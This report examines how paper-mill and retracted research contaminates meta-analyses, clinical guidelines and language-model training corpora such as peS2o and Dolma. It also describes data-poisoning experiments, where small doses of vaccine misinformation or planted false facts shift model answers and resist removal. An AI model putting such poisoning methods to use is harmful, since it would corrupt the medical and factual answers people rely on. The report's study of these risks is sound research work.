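An invented example shows how much damage a single fabricated study can do. Suppose four honest trials, each with 100 patients, test a drug for high blood pressure. Compared with a placebo, the drug raises pressure by 2.0 and 1.5 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) in the first two trials, makes no difference in the third and lowers pressure by 1.5 mmHg in the fourth. Each result has a standard error of 2 mmHg, a measure of how much it might vary by chance.

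The simplest kind of meta-analysis gives each trial a weight of 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise trials count for more:

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

standard error of the pooled effect = 1 / √(sum of weights)

Each honest trial has a weight of 1/4, and the weights add up to 1. The pooled effect is −0.5 with a standard error of 1. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pooled effect, from −2.5 to 1.5. This range includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant and the trials give no good reason to think the drug works.

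Now a paper mill sells a fifth trial, which reports a reduction of 6 mmHg in 400 patients. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the standard error to 1, so the fabricated trial has a weight of 1, as much as the four honest trials together. The pooled effect becomes (−0.5 + 6) / 2 = 2.75, with an interval of 1.4 to 4.1, so the drug now appears to have a statistically significant benefit.

| Trials in the meta-analysis | Pooled reduction (mmHg) | 95% confidence interval |
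|---|---|---|
| Four honest trials | −0.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 |
| Four honest trials and a fabricated one with 100 patients | 0.8 | −1.0 to 2.6 |
| Four honest trials and a fabricated one with 400 patients | 2.75 | 1.4 to 4.1 |
| Twenty honest trials and a fabricated one with 400 patients | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |

The last row assumes that the 20 honest trials also average −0.5. The fabricated trial still reverses the direction of the result but no longer makes it significant. Real trials of that size are expensive, but a forger can claim any number of patients for free.

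Many reviewers get some protection from using a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between trials and weights them more equally when their results disagree. A standard version of that model, applied to the third row, gives a pooled reduction of 1.0 with an interval of −2.6 to 4.6. The direction is still wrong, but the interval includes zero, so the result no longer looks certain. A forger who knows the field can weaken this protection by inventing a result closer to the others.

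### Removing retracted trials from real reviews

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran the same calculation on real reviews in the VITALITY project, published as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, and searched more than 82,000 citations for reviews that had pooled the trials' results. They found 847 such reviews, containing 4,095 meta-analyses that they could try to reproduce. They reproduced the original result in 3,902, then removed the retracted trials from these and recalculated.

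The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and at least one of the two changed in 20.6%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. These percentages differ slightly from the raw shares because they come from a model that accounts for meta-analyses sharing a trial or belonging to the same review. Small meta-analyses were more fragile. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with 10 studies as in those with 20 or more.

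Both direction and significance changed in 218 meta-analyses, or 3.9% after the adjustment. The researchers also counted a meta-analysis in this group if every trial in it had been retracted, since no evidence then remained. That was true of 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, so in most of the 218, the treatment's effect probably became unknown rather than switching between helpful and harmful.

The changes also do not prove that the retracted numbers were false. Removing any trial leaves less data, which alone can make a borderline result lose significance, and Xu and colleagues did not compare their results with the effect of removing sound trials. Removing trials retracted for data problems changed the direction of the result in 8.5% of meta-analyses and its significance in 15.7%, compared with 8.0% and 16.0% for trials retracted for other reasons. VITALITY is therefore a better measure of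 how much reviews depend on retracted trials than of how badly fraud has misled them. However, about 71% of the trials did have data problems, and for those the estimate that excludes them is better.

A smaller analysis supports the same conclusion. Prescrire reports that researchers recalculated 166 meta-analyses from reviews in the 25 most-cited medical journals, and that significance changed in 18 of them (11%).

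Retraction Watch had linked only 172 of the 1,330 retracted trials (12.9%) to paper mills. Individual researchers account for many of the others. *Top-cited scientists linked to quarter of retracted RCTs* (Chipman, 2026) reports on an analysis that found six people responsible for 22% of about 1,300 retracted trials.

Retracted trials also end up in reviews much more often than mill papers do. Reviews had pooled 312 of the 1,330 trials (23.5%). Tang and Cai's 385 citations refer to at most 385 different papers, or 3.7% of the mill papers on their list. The two studies searched different databases, and the mill list covers all fields, but the type of research probably explains much of the gap. Meta-analyses of treatments pool trials, whereas few reviewers would pool the mills' laboratory papers about genes and tumours. In computing, *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found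 that systematic reviews had cited about 30% of the retracted papers in its sample, though that figure includes citations that did not use the papers as evidence.

### From reviews to guidelines

A clinical guideline tells doctors how to treat a condition and usually relies on systematic reviews. Xu and colleagues searched for guidelines that drew on the 68 reviews containing the 218 most seriously affected meta-analyses. They found 157 in English, counting consensus and position statements. They probably missed others, because they did not look for guidelines that were in other languages or that cited retracted trials directly.

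Guidelines that cite a review often draw only loosely on its results. In one review of drugs against nausea after surgery, the combined results of 19 trials suggested that patients given droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea than those given granisetron. After the researchers removed the retracted trials, only three remained, and these showed no clear difference between the drugs. A 2014 guideline from the Society for Ambulatory Anesthesia cited the review but did not use that result. The review also compared droperidol with a placebo for dizziness, a possible side effect, and all eight trials in that comparison had been retracted. The guideline did call the safety of such drugs "well established", based partly on published meta-analyses.

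A 2019 Canadian fertility guideline advised against aromatase inhibitors, such as letrozole, as the sole treatment for unexplained infertility because they offered no benefit over clomiphene. One review it drew on had found no clear difference between letrozole and clomiphene in the number of mature egg follicles. When one retracted trial was excluded, letrozole came out slightly ahead, by 0.2 follicles. This change may not justify different advice, because the outcome patients care about is having a baby. *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, a letter responding to VITALITY, argues more generally that counting affected reviews and guidelines is not enough, because some outcomes matter far more than others.

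Xu and colleagues' average of about three contaminated reviews per retracted trial covers only the 312 trials that appeared in at least one review. Across all 1,330 trials, the average is about 0.6.

### Reviews that stay uncorrected

Review authors can recalculate their results and issue a correction when a trial they used is retracted, but few do. *Retracted randomized controlled trials were cited and not corrected in systematic reviews* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2022) examined reviews and guidelines that had included retracted trials. According to Gavi's *Retracted papers are used in clinical guidelines*, 127 of them had cited a trial without caution after its retraction, and none was corrected in the following two years. Another 239 had included trials that were later retracted, and fewer than one in 20 of these were corrected.

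Leading journals do somewhat better. According to Prescrire, the 25 most-cited medical journals had corrected or retracted 11 (18%) of their 61 affected reviews. Even in these journals, affected reviews usually carry no warning, which limits the value of an automatic retraction check. A retrieval system could also check every trial in a review's reference list, but it would then need to work out whether the review had pooled the retracted trial and how much the result depended on it.

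Reviewers can also screen trials before pooling them, without waiting for a publisher to act. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of ivermectin for covid-19 by Cochrane, an organisation known for its systematic reviews. The reviewers checked each trial against criteria including prior registration, ethics approval and plausible results. In the review's first update, these checks excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, and the remaining evidence showed no clear reduction in deaths. The 40% is not a fraud rate, because some excluded trials may have been sound but poorly documented.

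### Rare in general, severe in places

Citation studies support both a reassuring and a worrying view. On the reassuring side, Tang and Cai found mill papers used as evidence in about one in 670 reviews. Even if the true number were ten times as high, 98.5% of reviews would be free of them. *Quantifying structural vulnerabilities and resilience to research integrity risks* (2026) examined ten fields that make up 14% of biomedicine and found that most topics cite retracted work at or below the baseline rate.

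The same study found that 22% of papers in those fields cite an author with at least one retraction, and 6% cite an author with several. The cited papers are not necessarily bad. But a single author can reach a large part of the literature on a narrow topic, so one prolific fabricator could affect most of what a model reads about it.

The low overall rate is less certain than the large changes found in VITALITY, because it depends on which papers publishers have retracted. VITALITY recalculated results directly, but only for reviews already known to contain a retracted trial. Both findings can be right, since a randomly chosen review is very unlikely to rest on a fabricated result, but the risk is much higher for a treatment with only a few trials, as it is for little-studied molecules.

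### Suspect papers that publishers have left in place

Studies of retracted papers cannot show what happens to suspect papers that have not been retracted. Papers linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network are an example. The network was supposedly a research body in Bangladesh, but Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes it as a scheme for selling authorship. *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) reports an investigation that began after a researcher complained on Twitter in 2022 that a paper linked to the network had plagiarised their work. That paper named the network as its funder, but the investigators found no such organisation in the standard registry of research institutions.

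After some exclusions, a search for the network's name found 120 publications with 312 authors. Most appeared in established journals from publishers such as Elsevier and Springer Nature. Publishers had retracted only three by late 2025. The publications had 7,042 citations in total, with a median of 41, and only five had none.

McIntosh and colleagues give the mean as 51, but their total works out at about 59. The lower figure was probably left over from an earlier conference abstract, McIntosh, Draux and colleagues' *How a Questionable Research Network Manipulated Scholarly Publishing*, which also gives 51 and counted 123 articles and just over 6,000 citations. The median and mean lead to much the same conclusion here, unlike in Gracia's sample.

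McIntosh and colleagues consider the citation counts unusually high and describe the network's members as citing one another, but they do not report how many of the citations came from members. The network advertised for review articles, which tend to attract more citations than original research, so many of the citations may have come from outsiders acting in good faith. A sold place on an author list also does not prove that a paper's contents are false, since someone could buy authorship of a competent summary of real research.

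*Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed a larger set of nearly 2,000 publications into documents outside academic publishing. Policy documents had cited 57 of them, clinical guidelines 12 and patents 480. Of 278 authors McIntosh traced, more than 90% kept publishing after the network was exposed in 2022, and 23% were linked to a research grant.

The larger set is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Retraction Watch reports that each of the nearly 2,000 papers has a co-author who lists the network as an affiliation, yet *Beyond Retractions* found the network's name in only 140 documents. The larger set may include other work by the same authors, some of it perhaps legitimate. McIntosh argues that questionable research is as likely as other literature to influence policy and medicine. Testing that claim would require comparing these papers with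 ordinary papers of the same age and subject, and the counts do not include such a comparison.

The patent figure is the largest but the weakest evidence of influence. Patents cite scientific papers as "prior art", meaning earlier work that bears on whether an invention is new. *Discoverability matters* (2026) uses a dataset of nearly 45 million such references, of which 64.2% appear only in a patent's front section and 27.8% only in its body. Patent examiners add some of these references, and may cite a paper to show that someone has already described an idea, whether or not they believe its results. A reference in the body is more likely to mean that the inventor used the work. Only 12 papers appear in clinical guidelines, but an error in one of them could directly affect how doctors treat patients.

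## Audits of what training corpora contain

A language model can also learn from a fabricated paper directly, if the paper is in its training corpus. Some developers publish their training corpora, so anyone can search them for retracted papers. Gracia searched one large scientific collection and found about 12,200 retracted papers, most of them with no sign of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

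### How papers get into a corpus

According to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), nearly all large corpora include scientific writing because it exposes models to technical terms, formal reasoning and long documents. Much of this writing comes from free archives such as PubMed Central and arXiv. PubMed Central, the US government's collection of biomedical papers, held nearly five million publications when it was added to *The Pile* (2021). Researchers in fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv, often before peer review.

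Other developers start from a ready-made scholarly collection. *S2ORC* (2019) describes one that combines arXiv, PubMed Central, an archive of computational linguistics and other papers that are free to read. Soldaini and Lo (2023), in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC)*, cleaned this collection for training language models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, included the cleaned version, peS2o, in its public corpus Dolma and also used peS2o to train its OLMo 2 models. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the smaller OLMo 2 models were trained on one pass through their data, and the largest on about one and a half.

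Papers also enter training corpora through general web crawls, along with news stories and blog posts about them. The largest free crawl comes from Common Crawl, a small non-profit. It supplied over 80% of the text for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, according to Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*.

For its next models, the Allen Institute replaced peS2o with PDFs that it collected itself. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a crawler that started from academic sites and gathered 238 million documents, up to December 2024, without bypassing paywalls. After filtering, 108 million remained, and they supplied 13.6% of the text in the main training mix. Respecting paywalls may favor predatory journals, which usually let anyone read their articles, over good subscription journals.

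Papers behind a paywall can enter a corpus through a licensing deal. Taylor & Francis, Wiley and other academic publishers have sold AI companies access to their content. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot check which papers they cover or whether a publisher must tell the buyer about later retractions. Publishers could easily pass this information on, since they issue the retraction notices themselves.

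### What the filters test

Developers filter all this text before training, mainly to remove material that is garbled, repetitive or in the wrong language. Soldaini and Lo kept a full-text paper only if it was in English, dated from 1970 or later, and had a title, an abstract, at least five paragraphs and at least 500 words. No single word could make up 7.5% or more of the text. They also calculated how common the words in each section were:

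average log probability = (1/n) × sum of log p(word)

Here n is the number of words in the section, and p(word) is the word's frequency in a huge sample of web text. Soldaini and Lo removed sections that scored below −20, which were mostly unreadable, for example because of a bad scan.

A paper-mill product can pass all of these tests because it is a full-length English paper with ordinary scientific vocabulary. The formula scores each word separately, so shuffling the words would not change the score, and changing "reduced" to "increased" in the main result would hardly affect it.

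The filters for Olmo 3's PDFs have similar limits. The developers removed spam, documents with sensitive personal information, and anything that was more than 30% tables or 20% numbers. They also looked for pairs of documents that were at least 75% similar. That might catch two papers from a paper mill that differ only in the name of a gene, but one of them would stay in the corpus.

The Olmo 3 team trained a classifier to score the quality of ordinary web pages. Its examples of good text were mostly chatbot conversations, along with plain-language answers to questions, and its bad examples came from a general web crawl. The team repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the training data. A clear, well-written article about a fabricated discovery could score highly, because the classifier cannot check whether the discovery is real.

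Some developers use a model to judge the scientific quality of papers before training on them. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance pipeline that turns arXiv papers into training data. For one dataset, a model scored each paper from 1 to 10 on qualities including technical soundness, novelty and evidence, and the researchers discarded papers that scored below 8. This should remove much of the weak work, but not fabricated research that is well described.

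For a larger dataset of 1.8 million papers, the ByteDance researchers used a small model to remove only papers with clear defects. They then had an AI model write the plans and reasoning that might have led the author to each section, which doubled the amount of text. For a fabricated paper, this step would add invented reasoning in support of invented results. The pipeline also excludes errata, the short notices that correct published papers, as unsuitable training documents. This is reasonable for teaching a model to write papers, but it can leave an error in the data without its correction.

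Developers sometimes use other people's ratings to choose training documents. The OLMo 2 training data, for example, includes code only from projects that at least two users of the code-sharing site GitHub had marked with a star. Soldaini and Lo list no comparable requirement for papers, such as a minimum number of citations or an approved journal.

### Missing retraction checks

Soldaini and Lo list no retraction check among the filters for peS2o. The Olmo 3 developers describe none in their PDF processing, and the Common Pile's account of its scholarly sources doesn't include one either. The Common Pile checks each paper's licence, but a licence doesn't indicate a paper's quality. Hindawi, the publisher that retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles, used the same kind of open licence that the Common Pile accepts.

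Soldaini and Lo had a partial excuse for not checking for retractions, because their text ends in early January 2023 and the full Retraction Watch database became free to download only that September. Since then, checking a collection like peS2o has been fairly easy, because every document carries an identifier that leads to the paper's record in Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research. PDFs from a web crawl are harder to check because they may have no DOI and would then need to be matched by title.

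Developers could use audit results to remove or label retracted papers. Placeholder Labs has published a little-used collection of 41 million academic documents, each labelled with its type and year. Most come from Olmo 3's PDFs and the Common Pile's version of peS2o. Retraction status would be a natural addition to these labels. Gracia found that larger models almost always chose the corrected version of a legal text when labels in the prompt identified it, but did not test labels in training data.

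### Counting retracted papers in peS2o

Gracia started with 38,422 papers from the Retraction Watch database that publishers had retracted before December 2022. Each had a unique title of at least 30 characters. Gracia searched peS2o for documents with the same title and year, and found 12,651 matches.

Some matches were wrong, usually because they led to another publication of the same work. Gracia had planned to check 30 cases against a standard set in advance, and the program failed, with only 25 correct. Gracia then left the matching rule alone and checked 150 new cases, of which 145 were correct. This gives the published estimate:

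12,651 × 145/150 ≈ 12,229

The margin of error runs from 11,694 to 12,470. If the two checks tested the same thing, their results differ by more than chance would normally produce, and Gracia does not explain the difference. Combining them gives 170 correct cases out of 180 and a total of about 11,950, so the failed check changes the estimate only slightly.

Gracia's possible conflict of interest is a more serious concern than the study's arithmetic. Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which develops the study's measurement tool and has filed patent applications, so a finding that training data are full of errors could help the business. One AI model, Claude, produced all the readings in separate sessions, and no person checked the matches between retracted papers and peS2o. If Claude consistently misjudged some kind of match, it would probably repeat the mistake in a second session.

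However, Gracia recorded the plan for this part of the study before seeing results, reported the failed checks and published the data. Matching a title and a year is also much easier than judging whether a paper is fraudulent. Separately, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used the Retraction Watch database to build a test from 91 Dolma papers that publishers later retracted, which confirms that Dolma contains such papers. The study did not try to count all of them, so 91 is not an estimate of the total.

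About 32% of the retracted papers that Gracia searched for were in peS2o. The share was 48% in health and biology, where a false answer can do the most harm. These figures imply a share of about 17% in all other fields combined. Biomedical papers may be easier to collect because so many are in PubMed Central.

In a sample of 145 of the papers, 115 (79%) had no mention of the retraction anywhere in Soldaini and Lo's peS2o, which suggests about 9,700 such papers in the whole collection. All of them had been retracted by the time the collection's text ended, so timing alone does not explain the missing notices. The same problem occurs outside science. In a public collection of European Union laws, Gracia found that 95.5% of the errors tested were still there, although the EU had officially corrected them.

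### Why publishers retracted the papers

A retracted paper is not always false. Gracia used the Retraction Watch database to look up the reasons for the 12,651 matches. Because one notice can give several reasons, the shares overlap:

| Reason in the notice | Share of matches |
|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% |
| Paper mill or manipulated peer review | 22% |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% |
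| Plagiarism | 11% |
| Duplicate publication | 10% |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% |

Plagiarised papers and duplicate publications may repeat sound results, so removing them from a corpus would do little to make a model more truthful.

The 7% figure for falsified or fabricated data is probably too low, because publishers tend to state only what they can prove. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) reports that less than 2% of nearly 15,000 computer science retraction records, compiled by Tallinn doctoral student Anton Sokolov, cited misconduct over authorship. Yet Estonian journalists needed only a few WhatsApp messages, 20 days and $800 to secure a place as an author on a paper. Such sales happen in private and leave no clear trace in the published article.

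### A small share, and a minimum

peS2o has 38,972,211 documents, so Gracia's 12,229 retracted papers are 0.031% of them, or about one in 3,200. But most of those documents are very short. About 79% contain only a title and an abstract, with an average of 194 words, while the full papers average 4,382. If all the retracted papers were abstracts of average length, they would account for about 0.006% of the words in peS2o. If all were full papers, the figure would be 0.13%. Gracia does not report how many are full papers.

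Either way, the share is small. Retracted papers made up 0.031% of the documents, lower than the retraction rate of about 0.12% in Zhou and colleagues' survey of journals. This is partly because Gracia left out papers with short or shared titles and every paper retracted from December 2022 onwards. That cutoff excluded most of Hindawi's mass retractions, which came in 2023. Gracia measured how many matches were wrong but not how many retracted papers the program missed, for instance because a title differed slightly.

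Gracia's count of retracted papers cannot include fraud that nobody has caught. Sokolov told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that retractions measure "cleanup", not how much problematic research is still in circulation. If 1% of the documents in peS2o came from paper mills, the corpus would contain about 390,000 paper-mill documents, 32 times the number of retracted papers Gracia found. The 1% is only an illustration, but published estimates for biomedicine are higher, so a developer who removed every retracted paper would still be training on most of the fraud.

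### False claims outside the literature

Scientific papers are a minor source of well-known medical myths in training corpora. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched three public corpora for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. They collected documents that mentioned both halves of a claim, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each document in a sample supported the claim. In Dolma, one of the three corpora, 31% of the documents that took a side on vaccines and autism supported the link, an estimated 46,000 documents. The documents supporting the 12 claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research.

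Wakefield's retracted paper helped popularize the claim that vaccines cause autism, but deleting the paper from Dolma would leave tens of thousands of documents that repeat the claim. Cleaning up a corpus therefore requires more than removing retracted papers.

The balance is probably different for obscure subjects. Jia and colleagues chose claims that the public argues about, but few blogs cover topics such as the effect of one microRNA on bone cancer. In the same study, research papers were the largest source for the meanings of medical abbreviations, supplying a median of 46% of the relevant documents in one test and 33% in another. Papers may be almost all a model has to learn from on narrow technical topics, which are also where retraction rates are highest.

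### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has turned up in papers, web pages and AI models. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to produce detailed images of surfaces, but vegetative electron microscopy does not exist. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to two articles from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

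The phrase appeared again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. Both uses were probably translation errors and may be unrelated to the scans, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Neither paper could have got the phrase from GPT-3, which did not exist yet.

Retraction Watch (2025) reported that nearly two dozen papers contained the phrase by early 2025. Investigators treat it as a possible sign of a paper mill. One of the papers matched an advertisement for authorship on the messaging service Telegram, and Springer Nature retracted it in 2024. Elsevier at first defended another, saying the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the material was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

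Snoswell and colleagues then tested whether models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. It also persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

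This is good evidence that some models had learned the phrase, but weaker evidence of where they got it. GPT-3 was trained on Common Crawl and GPT-2 was not, which fits the explanation. But GPT-3 is also more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare details from their training data. The researchers also did not show that chatbots put the phrase into the later papers. Its use grew in the 2020s as AI writing tools spread, but authors could also have copied it from one another or made the same translation mistake.

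The filters for peS2o would have excluded the two articles from the 1950s, because Soldaini and Lo dropped older papers to avoid scanning errors. They would not have excluded the recent papers that repeat "vegetative electron microscopy", since each word in the phrase is real. A developer could block the exact phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove articles explaining that it is nonsense.

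The researchers could trace this error only because the phrase is so strange. An invented survival rate for a cancer drug looks like any other number, so if a model repeated it, nobody could tell from the wording which paper it came from or that the paper was fabricated.

### From presence to effect

Finding a paper in a corpus does not prove that it changes a model's answers. The model may learn little from a paper it meets once, or sound papers may outweigh it. Gracia found no effect when comparing a model trained on legal documents, including the uncorrected EU laws, with the general model it was built from. Gracia had predicted that the legal model would favor the erroneous wording at least five percentage points more often than the general model. The legal model favored the error in 53.0% of cases and the general model did so in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

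Jia and colleagues found that models were more likely to repeat a false medical claim when a larger share of the relevant documents in their training corpus supported it. The two claims with the most support were that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer and that magnets help arthritis, and none of the three models with public corpora rejected either. The share of supporting documents predicted the answers better than the raw number did, which suggests that documents refuting a claim offer some protection. But this is a correlation across only 12 claims. A claim with many supporters online may also sound plausible, and a model could accept it for that reason instead.

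Answers that match a paper's claims do not prove that a model trained on it. Paul and colleagues asked two sets of questions about claims from the 91 retracted papers. Olmo 3's answers matched the papers on 88% of one set and 85% of the other, but the researchers had used Olmo 3 to select the questions and had dropped those it could not answer reliably. Llama 3, a Meta model whose training data are not public, scored 85% and 76%. It may have trained on the same papers, but many of the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so it could also have guessed from the wording.

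The researchers then tried to remove the claims from the models through further training. One method lowered Olmo 3's score on the first set from 88% to 45%, but only from 85% to 78% on the second set, which covered the same claims in different words. A harsher method cut Llama 3's scores on both sets to 33% or less, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test of school and university subjects from 65% to 51%. Keeping a bad paper out of the corpus is therefore much safer than trying to remove its claims later.

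All of these audits depend on public training data, and the developers of the most widely used chatbots do not publish theirs. Meta lets anyone download its Llama 3 models but has not released their training text. Snoswell and colleagues add that copyright takedowns have hindered attempts to reconstruct such corpora. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether commercial developers already remove retracted papers or train on many more of them than peS2o contains.

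## Training experiments with false text

To measure how false text affects a model, researchers train one model with false text in its data and another without it, then ask both the same questions. Most of these experiments repeat a few falsehoods hundreds or thousands of times. Paper mills publish thousands of different claims, so the results don't apply directly to scientific fraud.

### How repeated text becomes an answer

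Suppose many authors in a training corpus discuss whether a drug works, and a share *s* of them conclude that it does. If the model gives "works" the probability *p* and "does not work" the probability 1 − *p*, its average error on these documents is:

average loss = −s × log p − (1 − s) × log(1 − p)

Pretraining reduces this loss, which is lowest when *p* equals *s*. The best-fitting model therefore gives "works" a probability of 30% whether 30 out of 100 documents support the claim or 3,000 out of 10,000 do. This is the main reason to expect the share of documents supporting a claim to matter more than their number.

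The number of documents still affects whether a model learns about a subject at all. One document changes the parameters only slightly, and later training can undo the change. Jia and colleagues found that the more documents in the training corpus used an abbreviation in its medical sense, the more often models explained it correctly, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.72. Only 12 documents in Dolma used "AVSS" to mean "afebrile, vital signs stable", and every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. Larger models generally did better on rare abbreviations.

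For the disputed medical claims in the same study, false answers had a correlation of 0.28 with the share of supporting documents and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. Both correlations are weak, but the negative one makes sense because a famous myth attracts many rebuttals as well as many believers.

The wording of a question also affected the answers. When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of the answers rejected the claim and 10% supported it. When the question assumed that the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", only 54% rejected it and 31% supported it. A model can therefore reproduce either side of a dispute in its training data, depending on the prompt.

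### Scattered errors and consistent ones

If a corpus contains equal amounts of true and false text, the formula predicts an even split. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

Tests of this kind can easily make a model look more truthful than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct answer half the probability and divides the rest equally among ten wrong ones. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov avoided this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers.

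When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the total to the correct answer, a modest preference. Smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct answer received between 43.5% and 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the wrong answers were slightly shorter. The correct answer was preferred over one false rule of a different design, so consistency does not fully explain the results. Overall, these models filtered out some random errors but almost no systematic ones.

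Medical claims differ from arithmetic because a model cannot work out from first principles what a gene does. The experiment still suggests that honest laboratory errors, which differ from one another, should do less harm than the same amount of false text whose claims are consistent with each other.

### A tiny dose of vaccine misinformation

Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues published the best-known experiment on false medical text in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, was concerned that developers train medical models on unverified web text. The team replaced a small part of a training corpus with misinformation and compared the resulting models with ones trained on the original text.

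According to the main result quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words) with vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles and made up 0.001% of the corpus. The 4.8% is the increase over the comparison model, not the share of answers that were harmful.

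The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the altered models scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks. This is unsurprising because a benchmark covers many subjects. If five of its 1,000 questions concern vaccines and the false text causes the model to get one more of them wrong, the score falls by a tenth of a percentage point.

The team also checked the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. This check should work well for vaccines but less well for a molecule that few people have studied, because the database would have little information about it.

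A 0.001% dose of false text can be a large share of the training text about a single claim. Jia and colleagues' figures for Dolma imply that about 148,000 documents in its 2.3 trillion tokens support or reject a link between vaccines and autism, with 31% supporting it. A sample of 100 billion tokens would contain about 6,450 such documents, 2,000 of them supportive. Adding 2,000 articles that all supported the link would raise the supporting share from 31% to 47%. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because the articles in the experiment covered vaccine misinformation more generally. Concentration on one subject also explains how the dose could have an effect while the roughly 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o, spread over thousands of subjects, might have no measurable effect.

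### False facts in continued training

Developers often update a finished model by training it further on new text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether such training could replace facts a model had already learned. They chose 52 simple facts and a plausible false alternative for each, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France. They presented both versions in the style of encyclopedias, news stories, forum posts and academic writing.

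The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on these texts, varying the share that was false. They then asked the models about the facts in several formats, including direct questions, multiple choice and sentence completion. Typically, 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version, and the last column of the table excludes them.

| False share of the training text | False answers | Approximate false share of answers that matched either version |
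|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–14% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 36–51% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55% | 70% or more |

According to the study's abstract, doses of 50% and higher changed more than 55% of answers, but the detailed results do not support this for the 50% dose. The figures in the table roughly follow the false share, as the formula predicts. But the total amount of text stayed the same, so a higher false share also meant more false documents. To tell whether the share or the number of false documents explains the results, researchers would have to keep the number of false documents fixed and vary the number of true ones.

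Knowledge of common, concrete facts changed more than knowledge of specialised or time-specific ones. Even the specialised facts were general knowledge, such as the atomic number of gold, and the original training had presumably covered them many times. By contrast, training data may include only a handful of papers on the function of a little-studied microRNA, so the result does not necessarily contradict the idea that obscure subjects are most at risk.

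When the researchers asked early versions of the altered models to justify a false answer, the models invented reasons to support it, such as that helium has four protons. A fluent explanation therefore does not show that the answer is correct. Questions in Russian about the same facts also drew fewer correct answers, though more of the errors were unclear answers rather than the planted falsehood.

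Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, changed little, but scores on a test of common sense fell sharply. A developer might notice the drop but could not tell from it which facts had changed.

### From a false answer to a false decision

A model might give a false answer without using it for anything else. To test this, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per country. They trained comparison models on the same number of true statements.

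The researchers then had the models play a game. The board showed eight cities, and the model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four of them. A fixed rule turned the answers into a choice of one city. The rule could correct one mistaken answer, so a false fact changed the result only if it affected several answers.

When asked directly, the models favored the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. But training on false statements raised the share of false capitals they chose in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

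The game also revealed damage that direct questions missed. With 500 statements per country, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one. False training also caused errors with no obvious link to the planted answer. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 fell by 26.4 points, while choices of the planted capital rose by only 10.3. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can select a third city.

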